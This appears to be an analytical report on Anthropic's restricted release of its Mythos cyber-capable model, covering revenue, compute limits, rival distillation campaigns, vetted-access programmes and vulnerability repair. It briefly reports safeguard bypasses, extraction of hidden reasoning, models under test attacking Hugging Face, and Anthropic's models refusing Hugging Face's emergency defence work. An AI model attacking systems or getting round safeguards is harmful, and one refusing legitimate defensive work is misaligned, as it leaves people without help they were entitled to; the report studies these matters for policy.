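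Growth did not visibly speed up when Fable 5 went on sale. Annualized revenue rose by $17 billion between the April and May figures, and by $18 billion between May and July, a somewhat longer period. A Mythos-class model may have added little to sales, but other factors could also explain the figures: Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 of its first 22 days, its safeguards blocked some work, and some businesses objected to the rule that Anthropic would store their conversations.

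Revenue rose fastest while Anthropic withheld its strongest model and slowest in August and September, when Fable was on general sale. Demand for AI coding tools was probably growing so quickly in the spring that it hid any loss from the restriction, so the timing is not good evidence that withholding a model increases sales. If selling Mythos Preview to everyone would have raised revenue by another 10%, annualized revenue would have grown by 72% between April and May instead of 57%, but outsiders would have no way of knowing that the restriction had reduced growth.

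Anthropic could make a better estimate from its own records. It could compare how spending on its other models changed after 7 April among Glasswing partners and among similar companies without access to Mythos Preview. The comparison would still be flawed, because Anthropic chose the partners and gave them free use of Mythos Preview.

### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown was much milder in dollars than in percentages. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the company added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. A growing company has to add more dollars each quarter to keep the same percentage growth.

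The slowdown is sharper in the monthly figures. July's run rate implied about $5.4 billion of revenue that month, and Blodget calculated that the rest of the quarter's total left little room for sales to have grown in August and September. 赵, in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, cites calculations that monthly growth fell from about 33% earlier in the year to between 3.4% and 6.6%. Ehsan's later figure for September implies monthly growth of about 4.5%. In October, annualized revenue rose by 14%.

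Price cuts explain only a small part of this. If usage had been the same without the $600 million of price cuts and discounts that Nolan reported, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. The true effect may be smaller, because lower prices probably encouraged some of the extra usage.

Seasonality fits the timing better. Business customers tend to use less software in August, and the rebound in October is consistent with a summer lull. Blodget doubts that seasonality is the whole explanation, because in that case growth should have recovered in September. Anthropic's sales also grew too fast in earlier years to show a reliable seasonal pattern.

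Competition is another likely cause. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models were weaker than its rivals' for a time, and says people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Astra came out on 3 September, so it cannot explain a slowdown that began in August. Cheaper models could have had an effect throughout the quarter. Blodget says companies are using Chinese models for some of their work, and 赵 cites Ramp AI data showing that AI usage was still growing fast while spending on it was flat at best.

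Anthropic may also have been unable to serve everyone who wanted its models, which Blodget calls a "high-quality problem". Anthropic's accounts give this explanation limited support. Its $5 billion of short-notice computing suggests that its long-term capacity was too small. But its total spending on computing rose 77% while revenue rose 47%. If only a lack of computing had held back sales, the two should have risen at closer to the same rate. Some of the difference is because short-term computing costs more, and some of the new capacity may have gone to research.

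Fable's data retention rule is the only cause on Mowshowitz's list that comes directly from a safety restriction. A bank that would not let Anthropic store its conversations might have stayed with Opus or gone to a competitor. Anthropic later relaxed the rule, which could have contributed to the recovery in October. To measure the rule's effect, an outsider would need to know how many customers avoided Fable because of it and what they bought instead.

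All these changes overlapped within a few months, and the public figures combine every product and customer, so nobody can tell from them how much of the slowdown each change explains. The slowdown can't be explained simply by Anthropic withholding its best model, because by August it was selling Fable to everyone.

### Whether Anthropic could have served Mythos widely

Some critics think Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it did not have enough computers to sell it. The best evidence comes from company drafts that leaked in March, before Anthropic announced the restriction. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos* quotes a passage in which Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve". Anthropic wrote that it was working to make the model much more efficient before any general release. In the same drafts, it described the model's unusual cyber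 abilities and a plan to start with a small group of customers who would test them, so Anthropic was concerned about both cost and cyber risk before the public argument began.

Anthropic was also struggling to serve its existing customers. In late April, Axios reported that customers were running into tighter usage limits and periodic outages. Richard Whaling, the lead researcher at the security company Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that he shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but thought the company probably lacked the computing capacity to offer Mythos at scale. Stratechery argues that a wider release would have made the shortage much worse, particularly through subscriptions, where customers don't pay for each use.

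OpenAI repeated the argument in a note to its investors. According to The Edge Singapore, OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and estimated that Anthropic ended that year with 1.4 gigawatts. The note adds little to the evidence about Anthropic's motive, because OpenAI was competing for the same customers and investors and cited Stratechery's analysis as its source for the claim.

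The timing of the general release fits both explanations. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic began a series of deals with SpaceX in May for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Fable 5 went on sale in June, after Anthropic had made the first of these deals and had new safeguards for the model.

*Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview purely for safety. The terms of the restriction support a safety motive. A company that is only short of computers can raise its price, set usage limits or keep a waiting list without asking what customers want the model for. Anthropic instead turned away customers who would have paid to use the model for ordinary coding. It also gave partners free use, an odd choice for a company trying only to make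 the most money from scarce chips.

The division between Fable and Mythos since June is stronger evidence. They are the same model, so the same request should need about as much computing on either. A shortage of computers therefore cannot explain why only some customers may use Mythos.

The two explanations for the limited release in April are compatible. Anthropic had a dangerous model and too few computers to sell it widely, and either problem could have justified the decision. The shortage matters mainly because it affects how much profit Anthropic gave up. As in the example where computing is sold out, a general release might have added little profit, because every new Mythos customer would have taken capacity from someone using Opus. Investors and regulators therefore cannot treat the April decision as proof that Anthropic would hold back a model it had ample capacity to sell.

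### What a week's delay might have cost Anthropic

Estimates of what the restriction cost tend to be vague. traeai's *Anthropic's Billion-Dollar Decision to Hold Back* (2026), a summary of a short video from Last Week in AI, puts the opportunity cost in the billions of dollars but gives no calculation. Anthropic's accounts make it possible to check what a cost that large would require.

Anthropic's revenue over nine weeks was about $8 billion at the second quarter's average weekly rate. The calculation uses two gross margins for that quarter: the minimum of 52%, and the 81% that would follow if 40% of Anthropic's computing served customers. The next table shows how much Anthropic would have lost at each margin by restricting Mythos Preview, if a general release would have raised its revenue by various assumed percentages. The table treats the sales as lost for good.

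| Assumed increase in revenue from general release | Gross profit lost over nine weeks | Gross profit lost per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.08 billion to $0.13 billion | $9 million to $14 million |
| 10% | $0.4 billion to $0.6 billion | $46 million to $72 million |
| 30% | $1.2 billion to $1.9 billion | $140 million to $220 million |

To lose $2 billion in nine weeks, Anthropic would have had to miss out on a revenue increase of 31% to 48%. That seems unlikely for a company that was already limiting how much its customers could use. The low end of the table is more plausible for April, when computing capacity was scarcest. The total loss could still have reached billions if the delay held up later models or drove away customers who never returned, but the public accounts do not show whether either happened.

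A similar delay would now cost Anthropic more because the company is larger. At October's annualized revenue of $81 billion, it takes in about $1.6 billion a week. If a new model would raise weekly revenue by 10%, each week of delay would cost roughly $65 million to $120 million in gross profit at Anthropic's third-quarter margins.

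## Charging for a model that few customers may use

A developer can still earn money from a model that it withholds from most customers. It can charge approved customers more, win their other business, gain a reputation, keep rivals from copying the model, and later sell a version with safeguards. Mythos shows how much each of these might be worth.

### Prices and free credits

Developers charge API customers by the token, a piece of text about three or four characters long. Input tokens, which the model reads, cost less than output tokens, which it writes. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic would cover up to $100 million of Mythos Preview use, and participants would then pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Nolan (2026) noted that these prices were about five times those of Opus.

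The credits cost Anthropic less than $100 million. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026) estimates a gross margin of about 70% at Opus prices. At that margin, serving $100 million of use would take about $30 million of computing. Even the full $100 million was little more than a day's revenue for Anthropic in April.

Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, also offers a way to work out when a customer should pay a higher price. A failed attempt wastes an employee's time, which he values at $17, so for a model that succeeds with probability p:

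cost per completed task = (cost per attempt + $17 × (1 − p)) / p

His typical task uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. Opus 4.8 costs $0.60 per attempt and, if it succeeds 90% of the time, $2.56 per completed task. The last column below gives the success rate at which each Mythos model would match that cost per completed task.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost per attempt | Success rate needed to match Opus |
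|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | $0.60 | 90% |
| Mythos Preview (April) | $25 / $125 | $3.00 | Cannot match it |
| Mythos 5 (July) | $10 / $50 | $1.20 | 93% |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | $8 / $40 | $0.96 | 92% |

At its original price, Mythos Preview was a poor choice for work that Opus could do, because it would have cost $3 a task even if it never failed. It made sense for work that Opus nearly always failed. If Opus wrote a working exploit once in 100 attempts and Mythos Preview did so once in two, each exploit would cost about $1,740 with Opus and $23 with Mythos Preview. Security teams could therefore justify a price that most other customers could not, although the title of The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster* suggests that it strained their budgets too.

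The later price cuts made the model competitive for ordinary work. Anthropic still charges twice the standard price for a faster mode of Mythos 5.2. Because Fable 5.2 is the same model, any premium on Mythos over Fable would be a charge for access to the restricted abilities rather than for extra computing.

### How much a few dozen customers would have to buy

Rolfes put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $30 billion in July, with some 900 million people using its products each week. To earn a tenth as much, or $3 billion a year, from a restricted model with fifty approved partners, a developer would have to charge each partner $60 million a year. OpenAI could raise the same sum by charging each of its weekly users about $3.33 a year.

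At Mythos Preview's price, $3 billion a year pays for about 83 million of Rolfes's typical tasks, or six trillion tokens, each month. The next table shows each customer's share for different numbers of customers, at both this price and the current one. One of those numbers is 200, roughly how many organisations were in Glasswing after Anthropic expanded it.

| Price and number of customers | Yearly bill for each | Tokens each must buy per month |
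|---|---|---|
| $25 / $125, 50 customers | $60 million | 120 billion |
| $8 / $40, 50 customers | $60 million | 375 billion |
| $8 / $40, 200 customers | $15 million | 94 billion |

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. To spend $60 million a year, a partner would have to pay for 3,000 searches of that size, or about eight a day. Amazon or Google could afford this, but the original terms allowed only cybersecurity work, and few organisations have that much code to check.

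Even with revenue of $3 billion a year, a developer with a 70% gross margin would keep $2.1 billion, so it would take four to six years to recover a frontier model's development cost of $8 billion to $12 billion. Frontier models stay ahead of their competitors for only months. A target of $300 million a year is realistic, and would require $6 million from each of 50 partners. Selling to vetted customers can reduce the loss from a restriction, but the developer still needs a mass-market product to pay for its research.

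That product may benefit from the restricted one. The Glasswing partners included Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase, Nvidia and three cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models. A partner whose security staff already use Mythos has less work to do to adopt Opus or Fable in another department. Nolan thought the launch left Anthropic "increasingly aligned" with the business and security customers it was trying to win. Outsiders can't tell how much of Anthropic's later revenue came from this, but an extra 1% of October's annualized revenue would be $810 million a year, far more than the credits cost.

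### PitchBook's argument that withholding was the product

Rolfes and Zabelin's *Mythos: The Model Too Valuable to Sell* (2026), published by PitchBook on 22 April, argued that withholding the model is itself the product. The two analysts reasoned that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, by joining Glasswing, had accepted Anthropic as the gatekeeper to an ability they could not build themselves. Two other partners, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, would learn about software flaws six to 12 months before outsiders. Their competitor Fortinet was not invited. A company that depends on such an advantage has a strong reason to stay on good terms with its supplier.

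PitchBook acknowledged that the model produced no API revenue and added, "We read it as a business model." Both statements appeared in *SpaceX's tiered IPO lockup aims to build a ladder, not a cliff*, a news page that also promoted the note.

PitchBook writes for investors, and its analysts judged the restriction by its effect on the company's value. They raised Anthropic's score for the durability of its advantage to ten for the first time. A critic worried about concentrated power could cite the same gatekeeper position as the arrangement's main flaw.

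The position was weaker than it looked. Rolfes and Zabelin reported that unauthorised users got in on launch day by guessing web addresses and using shared contractor credentials. A week later, OpenAI offered its security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of verified defenders. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lead in exploit writing falls within the analysts' range, so partners probably had an advantage, but only in exploit writing and until rivals such as Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up.

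Anthropic also stopped withholding most of the model's abilities when it put Fable 5 on general sale in June, and it charged 60% less for the successor to Mythos Preview. If the value had come mainly from scarcity, both decisions would have destroyed it.

Investors who followed the note's optimism would still have done well. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion by July. Rolfes and Zabelin had expected about $15 billion of revenue in 2026, and the company recorded $33.3 billion in nine months. A few dozen partners cannot have bought more than a small part of that, so the growth came overwhelmingly from models on general sale. In his July note, Rolfes based his case for Anthropic on businesses paying more for reliable models, with Mythos 5 as a premium product above Opus.

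Their prediction about the industry was more accurate. In April they called nonrelease an industry standard, and later that year OpenAI and Google both began major launches with selected customers.

### Distillation and model tenure

Restriction can also protect a developer's earnings from rivals that copy its models through distillation. These rivals usually get access through resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts. They especially want the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer, because it shows how to solve the problem.

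Copying shortens model tenure because the rival skips much of the research. The invented model from earlier costs $3 billion, adds $500 million a month in gross profit and would lead for eight months without copying. If a rival can copy it five months after general release, and customers then leave, the model earns $2.5 billion and never recovers its cost. If the developer first sells it only to vetted customers for two months, earning $100 million a month, the copy arrives two months later and the model earns $2.7 billion, or $0.2 billion more than without the restriction.

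The benefit disappears if the rival can learn as much from some other company's model. A copy would then arrive after five months regardless, and the restricted model would earn only $1.7 billion. In practice, customers would not all leave at once, but a cheap copy can also force the developer to cut its price.

American developers reported copying on a growing scale in 2026. In February OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American research, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The same month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) identified DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as the three companies behind the 16 million copied exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The delay for a determined copier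 therefore starts to run out on the day of general release.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, described campaigns by seven Chinese developers, with these totals for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
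| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Moonshot and DeepSeek had also been secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returning Claude's answers and keeping copies for training.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar attempt, which began in July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI gave no hard evidence. The policy journal Just Security concludes from the February disclosures that engineering alone does not explain why Chinese developers had seemed so efficient.

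### How far restricted access prevents copying

Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Every campaign it found targeted models on general sale. This is unsurprising, because millions of requests are much harder to hide among a few hundred vetted customers than among millions of customers.

Safeguards also gave some protection to a model that anyone can buy. Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, the best source, but gave up when the classifiers spoiled the results. It continued the project with Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because their safeguards were weaker.

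Rivals may be able to gain the restricted abilities without copying them directly. Anthropic found in experiments that distilling a frontier model can help another model gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Selling Fable for ordinary work could therefore help a rival match Mythos. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on the British tests in November, although Anthropic had seen nobody copying Mythos. Moonshot might have done this using what it took from Opus, its own research or both, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

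Technical defences are now an alternative to restriction for developers who want to stop copying without turning away honest customers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods cut the amount of data that distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

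These defences don't stop all copying. A 90% cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still leave 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic reported for all three companies in February. Developers who want to copy a model can also buy saved conversations from resellers, as SenseTime did. According to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026), this trade is much harder to stop than direct attacks. Even so, a developer that can block most copying while selling to everyone has little commercial reason to give up general sales for months.

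### Whether mixed motives discredit a safety reason

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Marcus saw the June release as proof that the danger had been overstated. He wrote that two months after calling the model too dangerous to release, Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and offered it to anyone who would pay. The timing did suit Anthropic, but the company had said in April that it wanted to release such abilities once it had safeguards. Fable's safeguards keep its performance on cyber tasks close to that of an older Opus model. The June release does not support Marcus's conclusion, because Anthropic did not put the exploit-writing ability on general sale.

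A danger can be real even if a developer profits from guarding against it. When regulators ban an unsafe drug, a competing company may profit, but the drug is still unsafe. Profit can also make a precaution last longer, because managers have less reason to abandon it. But restrictions that cost a developer little do not show what it will do when safety conflicts with profit.

Many of the facts people cite about motive are consistent with both safety and commercial aims. Anthropic gave partners free use and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, which helped defenders and introduced large customers to its product. Widening access after rivals catch up fits both aims too, because by then the restriction prevents less harm and earns less money. A shortage of computers could also have led to the limited launch in April.

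A company's choices reveal more about its motives when safety and commercial interest would have led to different decisions. Fable's block on writing exploits costs Anthropic sales to security researchers and brings it no obvious commercial gain, so it is good evidence of concern about safety. The classifiers meant to detect distillation are weaker evidence. Anthropic argues that copied models lack its safeguards, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* also treats copying as a safety issue, but both companies would want to stop copying even if the copies were harmless.

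The number of customers admitted is another clue. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of defenders with $10 million in credits, or at most about $5,000 each. Anthropic's $100 million in credits was roughly $2 million for each of its first 50 or so participants. The models differed in ability, which could justify some difference in caution. Still, a company that admits only a few large customers should be able to explain why other qualified defenders would be more dangerous than those it has already admitted.

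Outsiders could better judge a decision to restrict a model if the developer published, before launch, what would lead it to widen access, and later reported whether that had happened. A regulator could also ask for internal forecasts of lost sales and the safety staff's advice, and check which of them changed the decision. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's share-sale filing considerably downplays the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, investors who rely on the filing could underestimate how much revenue Anthropic would give up to keep a dangerous model off the market.

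## Selecting users, watching use and widening access

A developer that offers a restricted model has to decide who may use it, verify applicants' identities, watch for misuse, and judge when to admit more people. Anthropic and OpenAI handled this differently in April 2026, but their programmes had become more alike by the autumn.

### Applying to use Mythos

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains how security teams can get Mythos 5.2 with looser cyber safeguards. The program has three tiers, and the upper two cover penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

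| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids and flight operations | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

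Anthropic first checks identity. An individual shows a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks establish who the applicants are but don't rule out criminals with valid passports.

Anthropic asks for evidence of purpose from teams that want to write exploits. An established testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, and provides a recent contract, test report or client reference. Criminals would struggle to put together such a record quickly. But skilled researchers who work alone can't get permission to write exploits, because individuals can apply only for Defense Access.

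An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives reasons for refusing an organisation. Anthropic considers whether it might pass the model's abilities on to others, and whether a government could force the organisation to provide access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Approved customers may use the model on their own software and systems. A security firm that works for clients needs separate approval for each service. If its own staff run the model, clients may receive the finished work but can't send prompts. Every tier forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, and attacks that knock services offline or cause physical damage. Approval for cyber work does not loosen the biology safeguards.

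Anthropic's 30-day storage rule applies by default, and automated monitoring flags possible misuse for staff to review. Customers exempt from the rule can also join.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. On its developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access for all its users until it is back within the limit. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

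Much of this process relies on applicants telling the truth. Organisations declare that they have the required login security, and in-house red teams confirm that someone with authority over each system has agreed to the test. Anthropic usually can't tell from a prompt who owns a network, so its monitoring could miss an approved tester who attacks someone else's network.

### Choosing partners or setting entry requirements

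Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing. The 12 launch partners included Anthropic itself, and over 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly also joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

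Anthropic was betting that a few organisations maintain so much of the world's software that their repairs would protect everyone else. For most members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The short list also left fewer accounts to watch, but it excluded most ordinary security teams. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools this powerful. In April it had suggested that an independent body might be the best home for such projects in the medium term, which would also stop one company from choosing the members.

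OpenAI set entry requirements instead. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February and expanded it on 14 April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. The company wanted to use objective criteria and automate more of the identity checks over time. Its approach assumed that these checks, along with monitoring, could separate defenders from attackers on a large scale.

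OpenAI shared its restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, less widely than those numbers suggest. Most approved defenders got existing models with fewer refusals. GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to accept more security work, was only for the highest tiers, starting with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Rolfes and Zabelin described the model as open to thousands of verified defenders, but that figure is closer to the size of the whole programme.

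OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the access levels as they stood in May. When OpenAI asked for an exploit for a published flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit for use in a test environment but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the live attack too. OpenAI said this version was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only to refuse fewer security tasks. OpenAI was therefore mainly restricting who could use abilities that GPT-5.5 already had, while Glasswing partners had a model that other customers could not buy in any form.

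OpenAI's approach instead excluded anyone unwilling to prove their identity. OpenAI also warned that it might limit access for customers who don't let it keep any records, or who use its models through another company's platform, because it sees less of what they do.

Neither approach helps a company that discovers an attack before it has applied for access. In July, models that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to respond using Anthropic's models, but they refused, so it used an open Chinese model instead (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). Even a two-day review is slow for a company under attack. Defenders need approval before an emergency, or a faster, temporary route to access during one.

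By October each company had moved towards the other's approach. Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to applications on 6 October and transferred Glasswing members to the Specialized tier. OpenAI had meanwhile given GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of organisations that it declined to name.

### Unauthorised access through a contractor

Intruders got into Mythos Preview on launch day through an outside vendor's systems. Rolfes and Zabelin report that Anthropic confirmed on 22 April, 15 days after the launch, that it was investigating. The intruders used access set up for someone else, so they did not have to pass Anthropic's vetting or defeat the model's safeguards.

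An access list names organisations, but the people who use the model have individual accounts, and some work for contractors. As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 approved organisations each give 40 people access, and each account independently has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a given month. The chance of at least one theft that month is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. With ten people per organisation, it is about 39%. Limiting the number of users therefore reduces the risk substantially, but some unauthorised access is still likely in a programme of this size.

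Besides approving the organisation, Anthropic now requires teams with Red Team Access to use company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins, and to undergo background checks. They can add only members of the team named in their application. This should make it harder for a contractor to share a password, though the rules work only if customers follow them.

Restriction may still have been useful despite the incident, because a few intruders can do less damage than criminals could if they all had access. But a developer should rely less on a list of approved users when a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

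### Vulnerabilities found and repaired

Glasswing was meant to let defenders repair software before attackers had similar models. The totals below appeared on Anthropic's public dashboard and in its ledger of individual flaws on 2 November. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares most of them, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) adds the number confirmed.

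| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to the maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 217 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) uses the lowest count of fixed vulnerabilities, 217, from Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Garrity counted another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The dashboard's figure of 629 fixes is higher because it includes repairs by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. By the dashboard's count, maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws.

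The ledger and the dashboard also show different rates of repair. The ledger gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which suggested that repairs had stalled. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and its total rose by 208 over about two months. Repairs had therefore continued, but the models found nearly 12,000 more possible vulnerabilities in the same period.

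These totals also leave out most of the repairs that partners made to their own products. By early June, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. SecurityPal (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks was releasing five times its usual number of patches and that Oracle said it was fixing flaws several times faster. The same report counted only 75 repairs in open-source software. Large companies can assign paid staff to the work, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Outsiders can't count the repairs to private software, so they can't calculate an overall success rate for Glasswing.

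OpenAI reported a similar benefit from letting people scan their own code. It said its Codex Security tool had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities by mid-April. The two companies counted different things, so the results do not prove that OpenAI's tool was better. But both sets of results suggest that repairs happen faster when maintainers run the tool themselves, which favours giving them access over admitting more outsiders to send them reports.

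Some of the reports were also less useful than Anthropic's 94.2% accuracy rate implies. The rate covers only the 17% of findings that outside reviewers checked, and it counts findings as valid even if they are duplicates or maintainers decline to fix them. Garrity reported that Claude rated 91.5% of one set of findings as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Of 34 reports to curl that VulnCheck followed, the project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

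VulnCheck also treats the lack of attacks as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. But that number would also be low if defenders were repairing flaws in time, as Anthropic hoped, so it can't show whether the flaws were unimportant or the programme worked.

Checking reports has been the main bottleneck. Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities but had been able to review only about 6,000. Its new service scans projects that ask for it and sends the findings to their maintainers. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything at once, which gets them the information sooner but leaves volunteers to do the checking.

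Delay has become riskier because other people are finding the same flaws. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in the ledger in September and 1,670 in November. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 to deal with a serious flaw before Anthropic publishes it. Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. The longest normal wait for a serious flaw will fall from 135 days to 60. Shorter deadlines put pressure on slow maintainers, but if a maintainer misses one, publishing the flaw could also help attackers.

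### Four tests for widening access

A developer could widen access when its safeguards have withstood attack, when defenders have used their head start, when rivals offer the same ability, or when a date it announced has passed.

Testing the safeguards is the most direct approach, because it checks whether the developer can now prevent the harm that led to the restriction. But the result depends on how skilled the testers are and how long they try. Safeguards that pass can also fail later if someone finds a new way round them.

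A head-start test needs a realistic target. At the recent rate of about 104 patches a month, open-source maintainers would take about three and a half years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws still unpatched in November, and new reports would keep adding to the backlog. A developer that waited for every fix might never widen access, so it would do better to set a target for the most dangerous flaws in the most widely used software.

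The rival test measures marginal risk, so a rival's version should count only if criminals can use it. A fixed date is easy for outsiders to check and lets customers plan, but it does not by itself show whether release is safe. It works best as a deadline by which the developer must either widen access or explain why it has not.

These tests can give different results for different abilities, so a developer may be able to widen access to a model for ordinary work well before it does so for writing exploits.

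### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April Anthropic said it needed better safeguards before releasing Mythos-level abilities widely, but it did not say how well those safeguards had to perform. It promised to report on Glasswing within 90 days and set no other deadline. That promise did not commit it to releasing anything.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. It called for safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable 5 went on sale a week later with strong safeguards that also blocked much legitimate work. Anthropic may have resolved the apparent contradiction by accepting less precise safeguards.

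Outside testing before the launch gave Anthropic evidence that Fable 5's safeguards worked, but Amazon researchers found a bypass within weeks. Such testing therefore cannot guarantee that safeguards will keep working.

Defenders had not finished using their head start by June. An early count in Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* found over 1,500 confirmed serious flaws and almost 100 patches. Rivals had only partly caught up at writing exploits. Both results were reasons to keep Fable 5's safeguards in place, but not strong reasons to withhold the model, because those safeguards kept exploit writing from the public.

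### Opening Mythos to more defenders

Anthropic then widened access to Mythos itself in two ways. On 21 August 2026, it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that partners would build Mythos 5 into their security products. Customers would receive a patch or an alert but could not ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic also promised vetted defenders wider access to Mythos, which began in October.

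By then an open-weight rival had similar abilities. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, succeeded in 50 of 410 exploit tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Zhipu had published the weights by early September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June Anthropic had expected many companies to have such models within six to 12 months, but the first open one was available after only about three.

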